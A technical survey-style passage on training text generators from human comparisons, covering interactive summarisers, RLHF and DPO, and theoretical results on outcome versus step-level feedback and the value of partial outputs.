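Before the extended study, nobody knew whether people could judge machine-made summaries reliably. Gao and colleagues asked 12 readers to compare ten pairs of summaries of news reports. They also marked every important two-word phrase in five other summaries, a form of feedback that an earlier interactive summariser had used. Comparing a pair took 43 seconds on average, and marking a summary took 102. Comparisons scored 3.8 on a five-point scale of user-friendliness, and marking 2.4.

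A marked summary contains more information than a comparison, so these times are not enough to tell which method improves a summary more per minute. The readers marked about seven phrases in each summary, while a comparison is a single choice between two options. In simulations, the earlier system came close to the best possible summaries with up to 350 marked phrases, which would take about 80 minutes at the readers' pace of 14 seconds per phrase. Ten comparisons take about seven minutes but improve the summary much less.

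The readers were more reliable when the two summaries differed more in quality. On a scale from 0 to 10, a logistic curve fitted to their choices gives these chances of picking the better summary:

| Gap in quality | Chance of choosing the better summary |
|---|---|
| 1 | 62% |
| 3 | 80% |
| 5 | 91% |
| 7 | 96% |

The shape supports the Bradley–Terry model for judgements of text, at least for these 12 people and two topics. But "better" here means a higher ROUGE score, so some of the readers' apparent errors may be errors in the ROUGE scores.

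Gao and colleagues then used this curve as a more realistic simulated judge. On DUC2004, SPPI reached a ROUGE-1 of 0.381 after 100 comparisons, which was still lower than APRIL's neural critic had reached after ten. On DUC2001, 100 comparisons raised SPPI's score only from 0.323 to 0.325. With 100 comparisons on DUC2004, APRIL closed only 29% of the gap between summaries made without feedback and those made with the judge's true score as the reward.

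The tests with people point the same way but are small. In the 2018 evaluation, seven people all preferred APRIL's summaries to SPPI's on three topics, but an error-free simulated judge had answered both systems' questions. In 2019, seven readers themselves answered ten questions on each of three topics. In 15 of the 21 cases, they preferred the summary that used their answers to one made without any. Tossing a coin for each case would produce a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time.

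Seven people also compared summaries that APRIL and SPPI produced after interacting with real people. They were evenly divided on a topic about a single event, the removal of Checkpoint Charlie from the Berlin Wall, but chose APRIL's summaries 82% and 75% of the time on two broader topics. At least the comparisons SPPI learned from came from other people, so the test measured general quality more than how well a summary suited its reader.

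### Sharing the reward between inputs

APRIL starts from scratch for every reader and every set of documents. If readers largely agree about what makes a good summary, a reward fitted on old inputs should also work on new ones. Gao and colleagues built RELIS on this idea. It learns one reward for all inputs in advance, then trains a separate policy for each new set of documents.

For each set of documents with human-written reference summaries, the program assembled 3,000 summaries from randomly chosen sentences and ranked them by ROUGE, so no people took part in the training. It then fitted a linear score to 100,000 pairs, using features such as how closely a summary's words matched those of its sources and how much the summary repeated itself. Fitting the score to the ranks instead of the pairs made no significant difference, which is unsurprising because the pairs were derived from the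 ranks without error.

On DUC2004, the learned reward's ranking had a correlation of 0.62 with the true ranking, compared with 0.37 for the hand-written reward of Rioux and colleagues and 0.15 for that of Ryang and Abekawa. The next table compares the resulting summaries with those of three other systems and gives the average computing time per document set.

| System | What it learns in advance | ROUGE-1 | Training time | Time for a new input |
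|---|---|---|---|---|
| RELIS | A reward | 0.393 | 2 s | 34 s |
| Rioux and colleagues' system | Nothing (hand-written reward) | 0.372 | none | 31 s |
| DeepTD | A policy for all inputs | 0.336 | 1,560 s | 4 s |
| SRSum | A neural network that rates sentences | 0.393 | 810 s | 7 s |

RELIS and the system of Rioux and colleagues use the same learning algorithm, so RELIS's gain of 0.021 comes from its better reward. More surprisingly, DeepTD did much worse than RELIS, even though DeepTD trained its policy on the true ROUGE-based reward and RELIS had only an approximation for new inputs. The DUC datasets were large enough to learn how to score a finished summary, but Gao and colleagues explain that they are too small for learning a policy that works on every input.

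RELIS did not match the best systems on every dataset. SRSum scored 0.013 higher on DUC2001 and 0.018 higher on DUC2002. RELIS also does much of its computation when summarising each new input. SRSum takes longer to train but summarises faster, so it takes less total time beyond about 30 new inputs per training input. Gao and colleagues also proved a limit on how much errors in the learned ranking can worsen the final summary.

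### From summarisers to language models

Language models combine a shared reward with a shared policy. Ziegler and colleagues started from GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters. Their labellers chose the best of four texts, and the reward model r gave the chosen text the probability

P(choosing text b) = e^(r_b) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂) + e^(r₃) + e^(r₄)),

which extends the Bradley–Terry formula from two options to four.

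In two tasks, a model had to continue a passage from a book, either in a cheerful tone or with vivid physical description. After 5,000 human choices, labellers preferred the trained model's text to the original model's 88% of the time for tone and 86% for description. Using four times as many choices did not clearly improve the results. In a test where a known formula replaced the labellers, a policy trained with 20,000 to 60,000 choices was nearly as good as one trained directly on the formula.

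Summarisation needed 60,000 choices and produced policies that Ziegler and colleagues call "smart copiers", which copied whole sentences from the source but skipped irrelevant openings. Labellers preferred these summaries to human-written ones, but not to the first three sentences of the article. Some labellers apparently used copying as a quick check of accuracy, and the policy learned to copy. When choosing one of four Reddit summaries, the researchers agreed with the labellers only 46% of the time and with each other about 60% of the time.

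Collecting fresh comparisons during training also helped. For the Reddit posts, Ziegler and colleagues compared a policy trained with a reward fitted only to the original model's texts against one whose reward they refitted 19 times on texts from the improving policy. Labellers preferred the second policy's summaries 71% of the time. Collecting all comparisons before training, as APRIL does, can therefore fail when training takes the policy far from the texts that people compared.

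Stiennon and colleagues responded to the copying problem by working more closely with their labellers, training them, answering their questions in a shared chat room and checking their choices, until labellers and researchers agreed on 77% of pairs. They also used larger models. Labellers gave full marks for overall quality to 45% of the summaries from the 6.7-billion-parameter policy, compared with 20% of those from a model of the same size trained only to imitate human summaries, and 23% of the human summaries. Some of the improvement came from writing longer summaries, but after a correction for length, people still preferred the policy's summaries to the human ones about 65% of the time. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) later reproduced this work with the openly available Pythia models.

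Ouyang and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, moved from one task to many kinds of request. They trained versions of GPT-3 with up to 175 billion parameters. Labellers preferred answers from their 1.3-billion-parameter model to answers from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The largest models did somewhat worse on public language tests after training with PPO, but mixing in further training on ordinary text reduced that loss.

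### Direct preference optimisation

By this point the method needed a policy, a copy of the starting model, a reward model and a critic, each of them a large network. Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to do without the last two. Their method, DPO, starts from the same goal as PPO with a KL penalty, which is to maximise the average of

r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)],

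where π_ref is again the starting model and β the strength of the penalty. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out the derivation, which takes four steps.

1. Define a policy that multiplies each starting probability by a factor that grows with the reward: π\*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x). The number Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1.
2. Solve this for the reward: r(x, y) = β log [π\*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x). Substituting this into the goal turns it into β log Z(x) minus β times the average of log [π(y | x) / π\*(y | x)]. That average is never negative and is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the best policy.
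3. Subtract the reward of A from the reward of B. The term β log Z(x) is the same for both and cancels, like any constant that comparisons leave undetermined.
4. Put the remaining difference into the Bradley–Terry loss, with the policy in training in place of π\*:

loss = −Σ ln σ(β log [π(preferred) / π_ref(preferred)] − β log [π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)]).

The policy's own probabilities now play the part of the score, and training becomes ordinary supervised learning on the comparisons. (The logarithm of an output's probability is a sum over its tokens, so the same expression can also serve as a per-token reward.)

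In the bridge example, 73% of readers prefer B, which corresponds to a score gap of 1. If the starting model finds A and B equally probable and β is 0.5, the loss is lowest when the policy makes B about 7.4 (e²) times as probable as A. With β at 0.1, the ratio is about 22,000. A small β can thus turn a modest majority among readers into near-certainty in the policy. PPO with the same penalty has the same optimal ratio.

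DPO also shows that comparisons can be reused without a separate reward, which weakens one argument for learning one. SPPI discards each comparison after one update, but DPO keeps the whole collection and can train on it repeatedly. A separate reward can still score new outputs that nobody has compared, and DPO in its basic form doesn't use such outputs.

A small calculation shows why that may matter. Let the starting model write A and B with a probability of 10% each, and something else 80% of the time. With β at 0.5, these two policies have exactly the same DPO loss on the readers' choices between A and B:

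| | Summary A | Summary B | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| First policy | 2.4% | 17.6% | 80% |
| Second policy | 1% | 7.4% | 91.6% |

Under both policies, B is 7.4 times as probable as A. But the second policy writes B, the preferred summary, less often than the starting model did, and shifts probability to texts that no reader has seen. PPO would sample some of those texts, score them with the learned reward and make the low-scoring ones less likely. This helps only if the scores are accurate, and the reward model wasn't trained on comparisons of those texts either.

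### When a separate reward is worth its cost

Rafailov and colleagues reported that DPO performed at least as well as PPO with almost no tuning. They left open how well a DPO policy performs on unfamiliar inputs compared with one trained on an explicit reward. The main reason to prefer DPO, given in *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), is that a reliable reward model is hard to train and a poor one can spoil the policy.

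A fitted reward contains no information about readers beyond their comparisons and what its network had already learned. If it leads to a better policy than using the comparisons directly, it must be because judging outputs is easier to learn than writing them, or because the policy benefits from practice on new outputs. RELIS supports the first explanation, since its simple score carried over to new documents better than DeepTD's policy did. But DeepTD was not a direct preference method, and both systems learned from ROUGE.

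A separate score is also useful after training. *Explainable reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve alignment* (2025) describes a way to correct a trained policy's poor outputs. A reward model scores the policy's summaries of 500 Reddit posts and flags those below a threshold. A further stage, called XRLHF, then improves the policy. The table shows how often GPT-4, as judge, preferred the policy's summaries to those of a model trained only by imitation.

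| Training method | Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 70.4% | 68.4% |
| PPO with XRLHF | 79.2% | 72.5% |
| ReMax | 71.2% | 67.9% |
| ReMax with XRLHF | 80.4% | 78.1% |

All four methods in the table use a learned reward, so the results show that such a reward can help find and fix failures, but not that PPO or ReMax beats DPO.

*Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (Zhang and Ying, 2024) tested learning a reward against using comparisons directly, on tasks outside text. It revived the idea of using comparisons and then discarding them. The program makes a small random change to the policy's parameters, and the old and new versions each produce a run. Many judges compare the two runs. If 73% prefer the new version's run, the Bradley–Terry formula implies that it scored 1 point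 higher. The program averages this difference over many pairs of runs, then moves the parameters along the random change if the average is positive and against it if it is negative, taking a larger step when the difference is larger.

A test of the direct method used a 5-by-5 grid with random rewards and penalties, where each run lasts 20 moves and each move has a 40% chance of going in the opposite direction. Simulated judges compared whole runs. The direct method reached an average return of 1.94, compared with 1.80 for PPO with a learned reward, 1.71 for a version of DPO that collects new comparisons as it trains, and −4.13 for ordinary DPO. The margin of error was 0.09 for each, so the direct method's lead over PPO is slight.

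Ordinary DPO failed partly because its formula assumes that actions have predictable results. In this grid a run may win a comparison because a bad move happened to reverse, and DPO then makes the bad move more likely. Text generation doesn't have this problem, since adding a given token to a prefix always produces the same longer prefix. Zhang and Ying also point out that DPO stayed close to a poor starting policy.

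The direct method's drawback was the number of judgements it used. In the main test, each method collected 1,000 pairs of runs per update and had 1,000 judges compare each pair, which took a million judgements. In another test, with 100 judges per pair and a different model of how they choose, the direct method still beat PPO, by 2.02 to 1.63, but each update took 100,000 judgements. Zhang and Ying acknowledge that this may limit the method's practical use, and suggest reusing answers from earlier rounds or replacing people with AI judges. When so many answers are available, there is little need for a learned reward to save on them. But if a reader will answer only ten questions, the system needs to get more than ten updates from those answers.

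## How much feedback is lost when only the whole is judged

A reader who answers ten questions gives at most ten bits of information, whether the outputs in each question are three sentences long or three hundred. Longer outputs take more steps, so the limit on information per step is lower. Policy-gradient updates also become noisier as outputs get longer, though that is a property of one learning rule. Theorists have asked how many outputs or comparisons any method would need if nobody scores the steps.

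### What one answer can carry

A comparison has two possible answers, so it provides at most one bit, and less if the reader is unreliable. Suppose summary B is equally likely to be 1 point better or 1 point worse than summary A. The reader picks the better summary 73% of the time, so one answer provides only 0.16 bits about which is better. With a gap of 3 points, it provides 0.72 bits. Marking each token of a forty-token summary as right or wrong could provide up to forty bits.

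Whether one bit per judgement is enough depends on the score. If each output consists of ten binary choices and only one of the 1,024 possible outputs is the target, finding it takes ten bits.

Suppose first that the score counts the choices that match the target. A program can take any output, change its first choice and ask an error-free judge which version is better. Doing the same for the other nine choices finds the target after ten comparisons. Marking each choice in one output as right or wrong would also take ten judgements, so judging whole outputs requires no more judgements here.

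Now suppose the score is 1 for the target and 0 for every other output. Almost every comparison is a tie between two outputs that score 0. A random policy hits the target once in 1,024 tries on average, and has a 37% chance of missing it in all of the first 1,024. The first try provides about 0.01 bits of information, because its result is almost certain in advance. Ten marks on a single output would still reveal the target.

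### Recovering step rewards from totals

When the score is a sum of rewards for each step, regression can recover those rewards. Suppose each step is a sentence whose reward depends only on its topic. A summary that gives the cause of the bridge's closure and its opening date scores 6, one with the cause and the detour scores 8, and one with the date and the detour scores 4. The only rewards that fit all three totals are 5 for the cause, 1 for the date and 3 for the detour. But if every summary contained either both the cause and the date or neither, regression could recover only the sum of those two rewards.

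Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, proved how well a policy can learn this way. After each episode, their learner sees the steps it took and the total reward, and it estimates the step rewards by least squares. They assume S possible states, A actions, episodes of H steps, and a reward that depends only on the current state and action, apart from random noise. Their measure is the learner's shortfall from the best policy's expected return, added up over N episodes. (The field calls this "regret", which is different from the regret in models of how people judge clips.)

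If the learner knows which state follows each action, as it does when building a text, the shortfall grows at most in proportion to

S · A · H · √N,

ignoring logarithms. With a reward at every step, the best possible rate is H√(SAN), even when the learner has to discover the transitions as well. In both cases, four times as many episodes halve the average shortfall. Seeing only totals makes the guarantee worse by a factor of √(SA). With 20 states and 5 actions that factor is 10, and making up for it takes 100 times as many episodes. The true loss may be smaller, since Efroni and colleagues leave open whether a better method exists.

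The method behind this bound requires finding the policy with the highest plausible return, which is generally too hard to compute. A practical version adds random noise to the estimated rewards so the policy tries steps whose rewards are still uncertain. Its guarantee is worse by another factor of √(SA). Efroni and colleagues also warn that when good outputs are hard to find, the number of episodes required by the plain policy gradient, which needs only the total reward, can grow exponentially with H.

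The theorem still holds for text, but if each state is a whole prefix, the number of states, S, is so large that the guarantee is useless for realistic amounts of training. Ten binary choices give 1,023 unfinished prefixes, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives 2.5 billion prefixes of two tokens. Regression works in the example because the same topics recur in different summaries, whereas a long prefix hardly ever recurs.

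### One bit per episode

Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2021) reduced the feedback to a single success-or-failure label per episode in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*. They assumed that the chance of success is a logistic function of a weighted sum of d known features of the whole output. These features can describe qualities that no single step has, such as repetition. The shortfall still grows as √N, but with larger factors that depend on the numbers of states, steps and features.

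One of those factors is √κ, where κ is the largest possible value of 1/(p(1 − p)) and p is an output's chance of success. If p is always close to 50%, κ is about 4, but if p can be as low as 0.1%, κ is about 1,000. As with the exact-match score, a label that is nearly always "failure" provides very little information.

The √N method can also be hard to compute. Chatterji and colleagues give an efficient method for features that add up over the steps, if some policy can explore every combination of features. The efficient method's total shortfall grows as N^(2/3), so halving the average shortfall takes eight times as many episodes instead of four.

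*Dueling RL* (Pacchiano, Saha and Lee, 2021) replaced the label with a comparison. In each round the learner chooses two policies, gets one output from each, and finds out only which output won. With a Bradley–Terry score based on d known features and known transitions, the shortfall is at most proportional to S · H · d · √N, again ignoring logarithms. Chatterji and colleagues call a success label weaker feedback than a comparison, while Pacchiano and colleagues treat the comparison as an added difficulty because the learner never sees an absolute result. Either kind of feedback carries at most one bit, and both bounds grow in proportion to √N.

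Knowing the right features is a strong assumption. The features would need a separate entry for each of the 1,024 outputs to express the exact-match score for every possible target, so d would be 1,024. The theorems show that learning from one bit is efficient when a few numbers describe what people want.

### From scores to comparisons

In these guarantees, people judge every episode. An earlier algorithm in the review by Abdelkareem and colleagues also needs about one comparison per episode. To find a policy within ε of the best, it needs a number of comparisons proportional to HS²A/ε².

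Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, separated the human effort from the length of training. Their program sits between the readers and an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm:

1. It keeps a set of all the reward functions that fit the readers' answers so far.
2. When the algorithm needs a score for a new output, the program checks whether these functions nearly agree on how much better that output is than a fixed reference output.
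3. If they agree, the program returns that score without asking anyone.
4. If they disagree, readers compare the new output with the reference many times, and the program converts their votes into a score gap.
5. The program then removes the functions that no longer fit.

An algorithm that learns from comparisons provably needs no more episodes than it would with true scores, as long as it tolerates small errors in the scores. The number of comparisons it needs depends on how complex the reward function can be, and doesn't grow with the length of training. The algorithm must be given the exact formula for the noise in readers' judgments. Without it, the best policy can be impossible to identify, even if only two formulas are possible.

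The number of comparisons needed also grows as 1/α², where α is the smallest slope of the logistic curve over all possible score gaps. The slope falls from 0.25 at a gap of 0 to about 0.0003 at a gap of 8, which multiplies the number of comparisons by more than 500,000. So many are needed because outputs 8 and 9 points better than the reference both win practically every time, which makes them hard to tell apart. Comparing outputs of similar quality would avoid much of this increase, but the program always uses the same reference.

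*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion for a method that fits no reward model. It describes learning from comparisons as "almost no harder" than classic reinforcement learning and suggests that the reward-model stage may be unnecessary.

Wang, Liu and Jin's result applies to readers' comparisons of whole outputs only if the algorithm can already learn from one score per output. They therefore show that comparisons can replace final scores with little added difficulty, but leave open how much feedback is lost by giving a final score instead of a score for every step.

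### The case that outcomes are enough

Researchers call feedback on every step "process supervision" and feedback on the finished output "outcome supervision". In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) argue that outcome supervision is statistically no harder than process supervision, up to factors polynomial in the output's length. They conclude that any advantage of process supervision in experiments probably comes from the algorithms, not from information that outcome supervision lacks.

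Their learner receives a fixed collection of n outputs with total scores, fits a reward for each step by least squares, and passes these rewards to any algorithm that needs them. The danger is that the learner then trains a policy whose outputs differ from those in the collection. How much they differ is measured by a coverage number C. If the new policy takes an action in some state with probability 50%, and the policy that produced the data did so with probability 5%, the ratio is 10. C is the largest such ratio over all states and actions. The error in the estimated return of the new policy is then at most proportional to

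H^(3/2) · √(C · log M / n),

where M is the number of reward functions the learner considers. Keeping the error fixed takes eight times as much data when the outputs are twice as long, and ten times as much when C is ten times larger.

Earlier analyses used the ratio for whole outputs, which can be much larger. Suppose the data come from a policy that makes ten binary choices by coin flip, and the new policy always makes the right choice. If the state records only the position in the sequence, C is 2, because the new policy makes each right choice twice as often. The ratio for the whole correct output is 1,024.

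It is surprising that the smaller number is enough, because errors in the fitted step rewards can cancel. If the first half of an output is scored 1 point too high and the second half 1 point too low, the total is still correct. But a new policy might combine the overrated half with a different ending, and the errors might no longer cancel. Jia and colleagues showed that shared states limit this problem. Suppose two beginnings lead to the same state, and the data contain both of them with the same two endings. If the first beginning is overrated by 1, both endings must be underrated by 1 for the totals to fit. The second beginning must then also be overrated by 1, so the errors still cancel when a policy combines the pieces in a new way.

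The result extends to comparisons and to DPO, with an extra factor of V·e^(2V) in the error, where V is the range of possible total scores. Jia and colleagues regard the exponential part as a basic property of the Bradley–Terry model, for the same reason that large gaps were a problem in the previous method.

They also state the main limit for text. When the state is the whole prefix, only one beginning leads to each state, so there is nothing to recombine. The last state contains the entire output, so C is as large as the ratio for whole outputs. In the binary example, C rises from 2 to 1,024.

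### A task where the hints cancel

*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies a case that the first paper left for future work, in which the learner has to produce its own data. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, three of its four authors, also worked on the first paper, and here they show the limits of their own theorem.

One result favours outcome supervision. Chen and colleagues assume that some dataset, which the learner doesn't have yet, could cover every policy the learner might choose. The task's coverability is the smallest coverage number such a dataset could achieve. Their learner finds a policy within ε of the best after a number of episodes proportional to coverability · H³/ε², multiplied by a measure of how many functions it has to consider. This is at most about H times as many episodes as a comparable method needs when it sees every step's reward.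 The same rate holds for Bradley–Terry comparisons, apart from constants.

The learner collects data by following its new policy for the first h steps and a fixed reference policy for the rest, once for each h from 1 to H. Combining beginnings and endings in different ways helps separate their contributions to the total.

The unfavourable part is a task with only two steps. The first step chooses a direction in a space with d dimensions, and one direction is the hidden target. The choice of the second step makes no difference. Closeness to the target is 1 for the target itself and at most 2/3 for every other direction available. The average rewards are:

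| Closeness of the first step | Reward for step 1 | Reward for step 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the target) | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| −0.5 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

When a learner sees the separate rewards, the second reward shows how close each guess was, so the learner can try a limited number of directions and calculate the target in about d²/ε² episodes. A learner that sees only totals gets the same average for every wrong guess, and Chen and colleagues proved that the number of episodes it needs grows exponentially with d. With 100 dimensions, the task can have more than 600 million directions to try, while d² is 10,000.

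The hint in this task has the form of potential shaping because the first step adds a reward for closeness and the second subtracts it. Someone who already knows the target supplies the potential. The theorem shows how valuable such hints can be, but not that people who mark the steps of a real task can provide them.

Both theorems are correct, but they make different assumptions about coverage. In the two-step task, each direction leads to a different state, so the coverability is as large as the number of directions. The theorem of Jia and colleagues would require data that already include the target often enough, and the totals would identify the target in such data. The learner in the second paper has to find the target first. With step rewards, it can skip most of the search because those rewards change linearly with direction, so a few guesses reveal the rest. The sum of the two rewards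 lacks this linear structure and has only a single spike.

### Fitting the reward first can leave a policy stuck

Chen and colleagues also found a problem with fitting a reward first and then training on it, even when the learner keeps collecting new data. In their example, only the second step matters, and the learner considers two reward functions:

| | Reward for step 1 | Step 2, option A | Step 2, option B | Total with A | Total with B |
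|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Wrong rewards | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

Suppose the learner has only tried option B. Both functions predict B's total of 0.39 exactly, so the learner may select the wrong one. It then rates B higher, keeps choosing it and never collects the data that would correct the error, however long it trains. The method of Chen and colleagues prevents this by choosing the reward function and the policy's expected return together, favouring combinations with a higher expected return. The true reward function predicts 0.40 for A, so the learner tries A.

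The permanent loss is only 0.01, and the example assumes that the learner always breaks the tie the wrong way. But it shows that fresh outputs from the current policy are not always enough, and that some outputs have to come from options the policy currently ranks lower. Wang, Liu and Jin similarly argue that fitting a complete reward function before training requires suitable outputs, and that without good existing data, collecting them is an exploration problem at least as hard as reinforcement learning itself.

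### What coverage means for a language model

The coverage condition is less demanding than the number of possible texts suggests, because a language model doesn't start with random text. If a share p of its answers to a question are good, then a policy that writes only those answers, in the same proportions, has a coverage number of 1/p. This number is 2 for a question that the starting model answers correctly half the time, and about 200 for the earlier example with 24 intermediate results, where about 0.5% of attempts succeed. Using only final scores should therefore lose little feedback on tasks where the starting model often succeeds, and much more on tasks where it almost never does.

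Experiments fit this only roughly. In tests by Fu and colleagues, the untrained model solved 5.6% of the problems of length 16, which would mean a coverage number of about 18, yet rewarding only correct final answers barely improved it. The average can include many problems that the model never solves, for which the coverage number is very large. Scoring each step would help with those problems because the model can correct its first step before it has produced a complete solution.

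These theorems count episodes, not the effort of judging them. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) compares the two kinds of supervision for a fixed number of examples, and illustrates them with an assistant that checks legal compliance in 12 reasoning steps. Process supervision requires a label for every step, from an expert or a process reward model, while outcome supervision requires only the final verdict. If each label took equal effort, the same total effort would cover 12 times as many examples with outcome labels. The extra examples could outweigh a moderate statistical disadvantage, but they would make almost no difference in the two-step task with 100 dimensions.

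## What an unfinished output is worth

Anyone who labels the steps of an output has to decide what the label measures. The phrase "score of a prefix" can mean three different things:

- The **stopping score** is the score a reader would give if the output ended there. The table of bridge summaries lists stopping scores.
- The **value** is the final score expected if the current policy completes the prefix.
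- The **learned score** is the number that a reward network returns when it receives the prefix as input.

The stopping score and the value are equal for a finished output, and the learned score is an estimate of both, but all three can differ widely for a prefix.

The dull opening of summary B has a stopping score of 1. Suppose the policy goes on to the cracks and the closure 75% of the time, for a final score of 8, and otherwise adds more history, for a final score of 2. The value of the opening is then 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 2 = 6.5. If A's opening leads to summaries that average 6, B's opening has the higher value, although its stopping score is 4 points lower. An opening can also have a higher stopping score but a lower value. "The city closed the bridge for five reasons" is a good first line, but if the sources give only two, no accurate continuation can list five.

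Proofs by contradiction are a more extreme case. A proof that √2 is irrational usually begins by assuming that √2 is a fraction. A proof that stopped there would earn no marks. But a policy that has learned the standard argument will complete it almost every time, so the value of this opening is close to that of a full proof.

In mathematics, researchers often judge a prefix by whether it contains an error. The opening assumption of a proof by contradiction passes, because assuming the opposite is a legitimate step. A line that restates the problem also passes, though it doesn't advance the proof. A wrong line fails, even if the policy would go on to correct it. Unlike a prefix's value, its correctness doesn't depend on what the policy is likely to write next.

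### Value depends on who finishes

If the policy followed B's opening with the good ending only 25% of the time, the same opening would have a value of 3.5 instead of 6.5. Values therefore change as training changes the policy, and labels collected from an early policy go out of date.

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, examined what this means for rewarding the steps of mathematical solutions. They let a separate model, the "prover", finish each prefix, and rewarded a step by its progress, which is the prover's chance of success after the step minus its chance before. These invented numbers show why the choice of prover matters:

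| Prover | Success after a useful step | Success after a wrong step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 2% | 0% | 2 points |
| Medium | 60% | 15% | 45 points |
| Strong | 99% | 97% | 2 points |

A very strong prover solves the problem after almost any step, and a very weak one almost never solves it, so neither helps distinguish good steps from bad ones. Setlur and colleagues found that a prover weaker than the policy being trained can still improve it, if the prover's success depends on the steps the policy takes.

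They rewarded each step for the change in value it made, because a high value after a step may be due to earlier steps. In one of their examples, a step from a promising prefix lowers the chance of success by 5 points, while a step from a poorer prefix raises it by 20. A search that keeps the prefixes with the highest values keeps the harmful step and drops the helpful one.

Using the policy as its own prover would add nothing, since the policy gradient already favours steps that raise the policy's own chance of success. With a different prover, the method credits each step only with its own progress. If it also added the progress of all later steps, the intermediate values would cancel, as in potential shaping, and the choice of prover would no longer affect the average update. Because the method does not cancel them, a step can earn a bonus for helping the prover even if the policy cannot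 make use of that step.

In tests on models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, reinforcement learning with progress rewards needed five to six times fewer samples than learning from final answers alone, and reached more than 6% higher accuracy. Earlier attempts with automatically labelled steps had gained only 1–2%.

### What a learned reward returns for a prefix

When people compare only finished outputs, the Bradley–Terry loss contains only the scores of finished outputs, so changing the score of a prefix doesn't change the loss. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) state as a theorem in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that a reward minimising the loss on complete outputs may assign any value to a prefix. In their extreme example, the reward is correct for every finished output and zero for every prefix, so it fits the comparisons perfectly but gives no guidance before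 the last token.

The theorem concerns what the data allow, but a trained network need not behave so badly. The same network processes finished and unfinished texts, and a prefix that ends with a full stop looks much like a short finished output. The learned score therefore probably resembles the stopping score more than the value.

In *From Outcomes to Processes*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025) took pairs of chatbot responses in which people had preferred one, cut both to the same number of tokens, and checked whether ordinary reward models still scored the preferred one higher. The models did so 57% of the time at 5 tokens and 60% at 50 tokens, compared with 50% for guessing. They agreed more often with language models that judged only the shortened responses, over 65% of the time at every length.

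The low figures are only partly due to errors by the reward models. Five tokens contain little information about which response will turn out better, so even a perfect predictor of value would often pick the wrong one. Even when responses are complete, reward models do not reproduce every human choice between them.

Other measurements look more favourable. *InCo-DPO* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.81 between a reward model's score for the first 100 tokens of a response and its score for the whole response. But some responses were shorter than 100 tokens, so their two scores were identical. A single correlation across many instructions can also be high because some instructions get high scores whatever the response. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) found, on 50 prompts, that the correlation rises steadily as the text grows. It must eventually rise, because the longest prefix is the whole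 response. A learned score may therefore be a poor guide at the start of an output, where the policy has the most freedom, and a usable one later.

Rashid and colleagues proposed training the reward on prefixes as well. If people preferred summary B to summary A, they label each prefix of B as preferred to the prefix of A with the same length. Nobody has judged these prefixes, and B's opening, read alone, is plainly worse than A's. But over many comparisons, the score gap between two prefixes reflects how often outputs that begin with one beat outputs that begin with the other.

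This is a kind of value, but it depends on how whoever wrote the dataset's outputs finished them, not on how the current policy would, and it reflects the chance of winning rather than the average final score. Suppose one opening always leads to a 5, while another leads to an 8 in 60% of cases and to a 0 otherwise. The second averages 4.8, but the Bradley–Terry model predicts that its outputs will win 57% of the comparisons. A single number per prefix may not fit all such winning chances, because averaging over endings can produce chances that don't follow the Bradley–Terry model.

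To test the method, Rashid and colleagues left the language model unchanged and used the reward to adjust the probability of each next token. The table gives the average score of 100 Reddit summaries and 100 dialogue responses, measured with a separate reward model for complete outputs.

| Guidance for each token | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.11 | −1.42 |
| Reward fitted to finished outputs | 1.57 | −0.97 |
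| Reward fitted to prefixes, most probable token | 2.06 | −0.97 |
| Reward fitted to prefixes, random sampling | 2.36 | −0.88 |

The method with a reward trained only on finished outputs always chose the highest-scoring token, so the third row is the fair comparison. The gain in that row is 0.49 for summaries, with a standard error of about 0.3, and there is no gain for dialogue. Even the reward trained without prefixes was much better than no guidance, so its scores for prefixes were far from arbitrary in practice.

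### Finishing the output many times

The direct way to estimate a prefix's value is to have the policy complete it several times and average the final scores. This is impractical in many reinforcement-learning tasks because the program cannot return to an earlier state, but with text it can give the same prefix back to the model.

Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, used this to replace the critic in PPO. For each response to a mathematics problem, their program does the following:

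1. It splits the response into reasoning steps.
2. At the start of each step, it has the current policy write nine new continuations from that point.
3. It takes the share of continuations with a correct answer as the value of the prefix.
4. It gives every token in a step the same weight, which is the value after the step minus the value before it. For the last step, the response's actual score replaces the value after it.
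5. It updates the policy with PPO on the original responses only, and discards the continuations.

If three of nine continuations started just before a step succeed, and seven of nine started just after it succeed, the step's weight is 4/9, or 0.44. Such estimates are noisy. When the true chance of success is 50%, an estimate from nine continuations has a standard error of 17 percentage points, and the difference between two independent estimates has a standard error of 24 points. But these errors average out over many responses, unlike a critic's bias.

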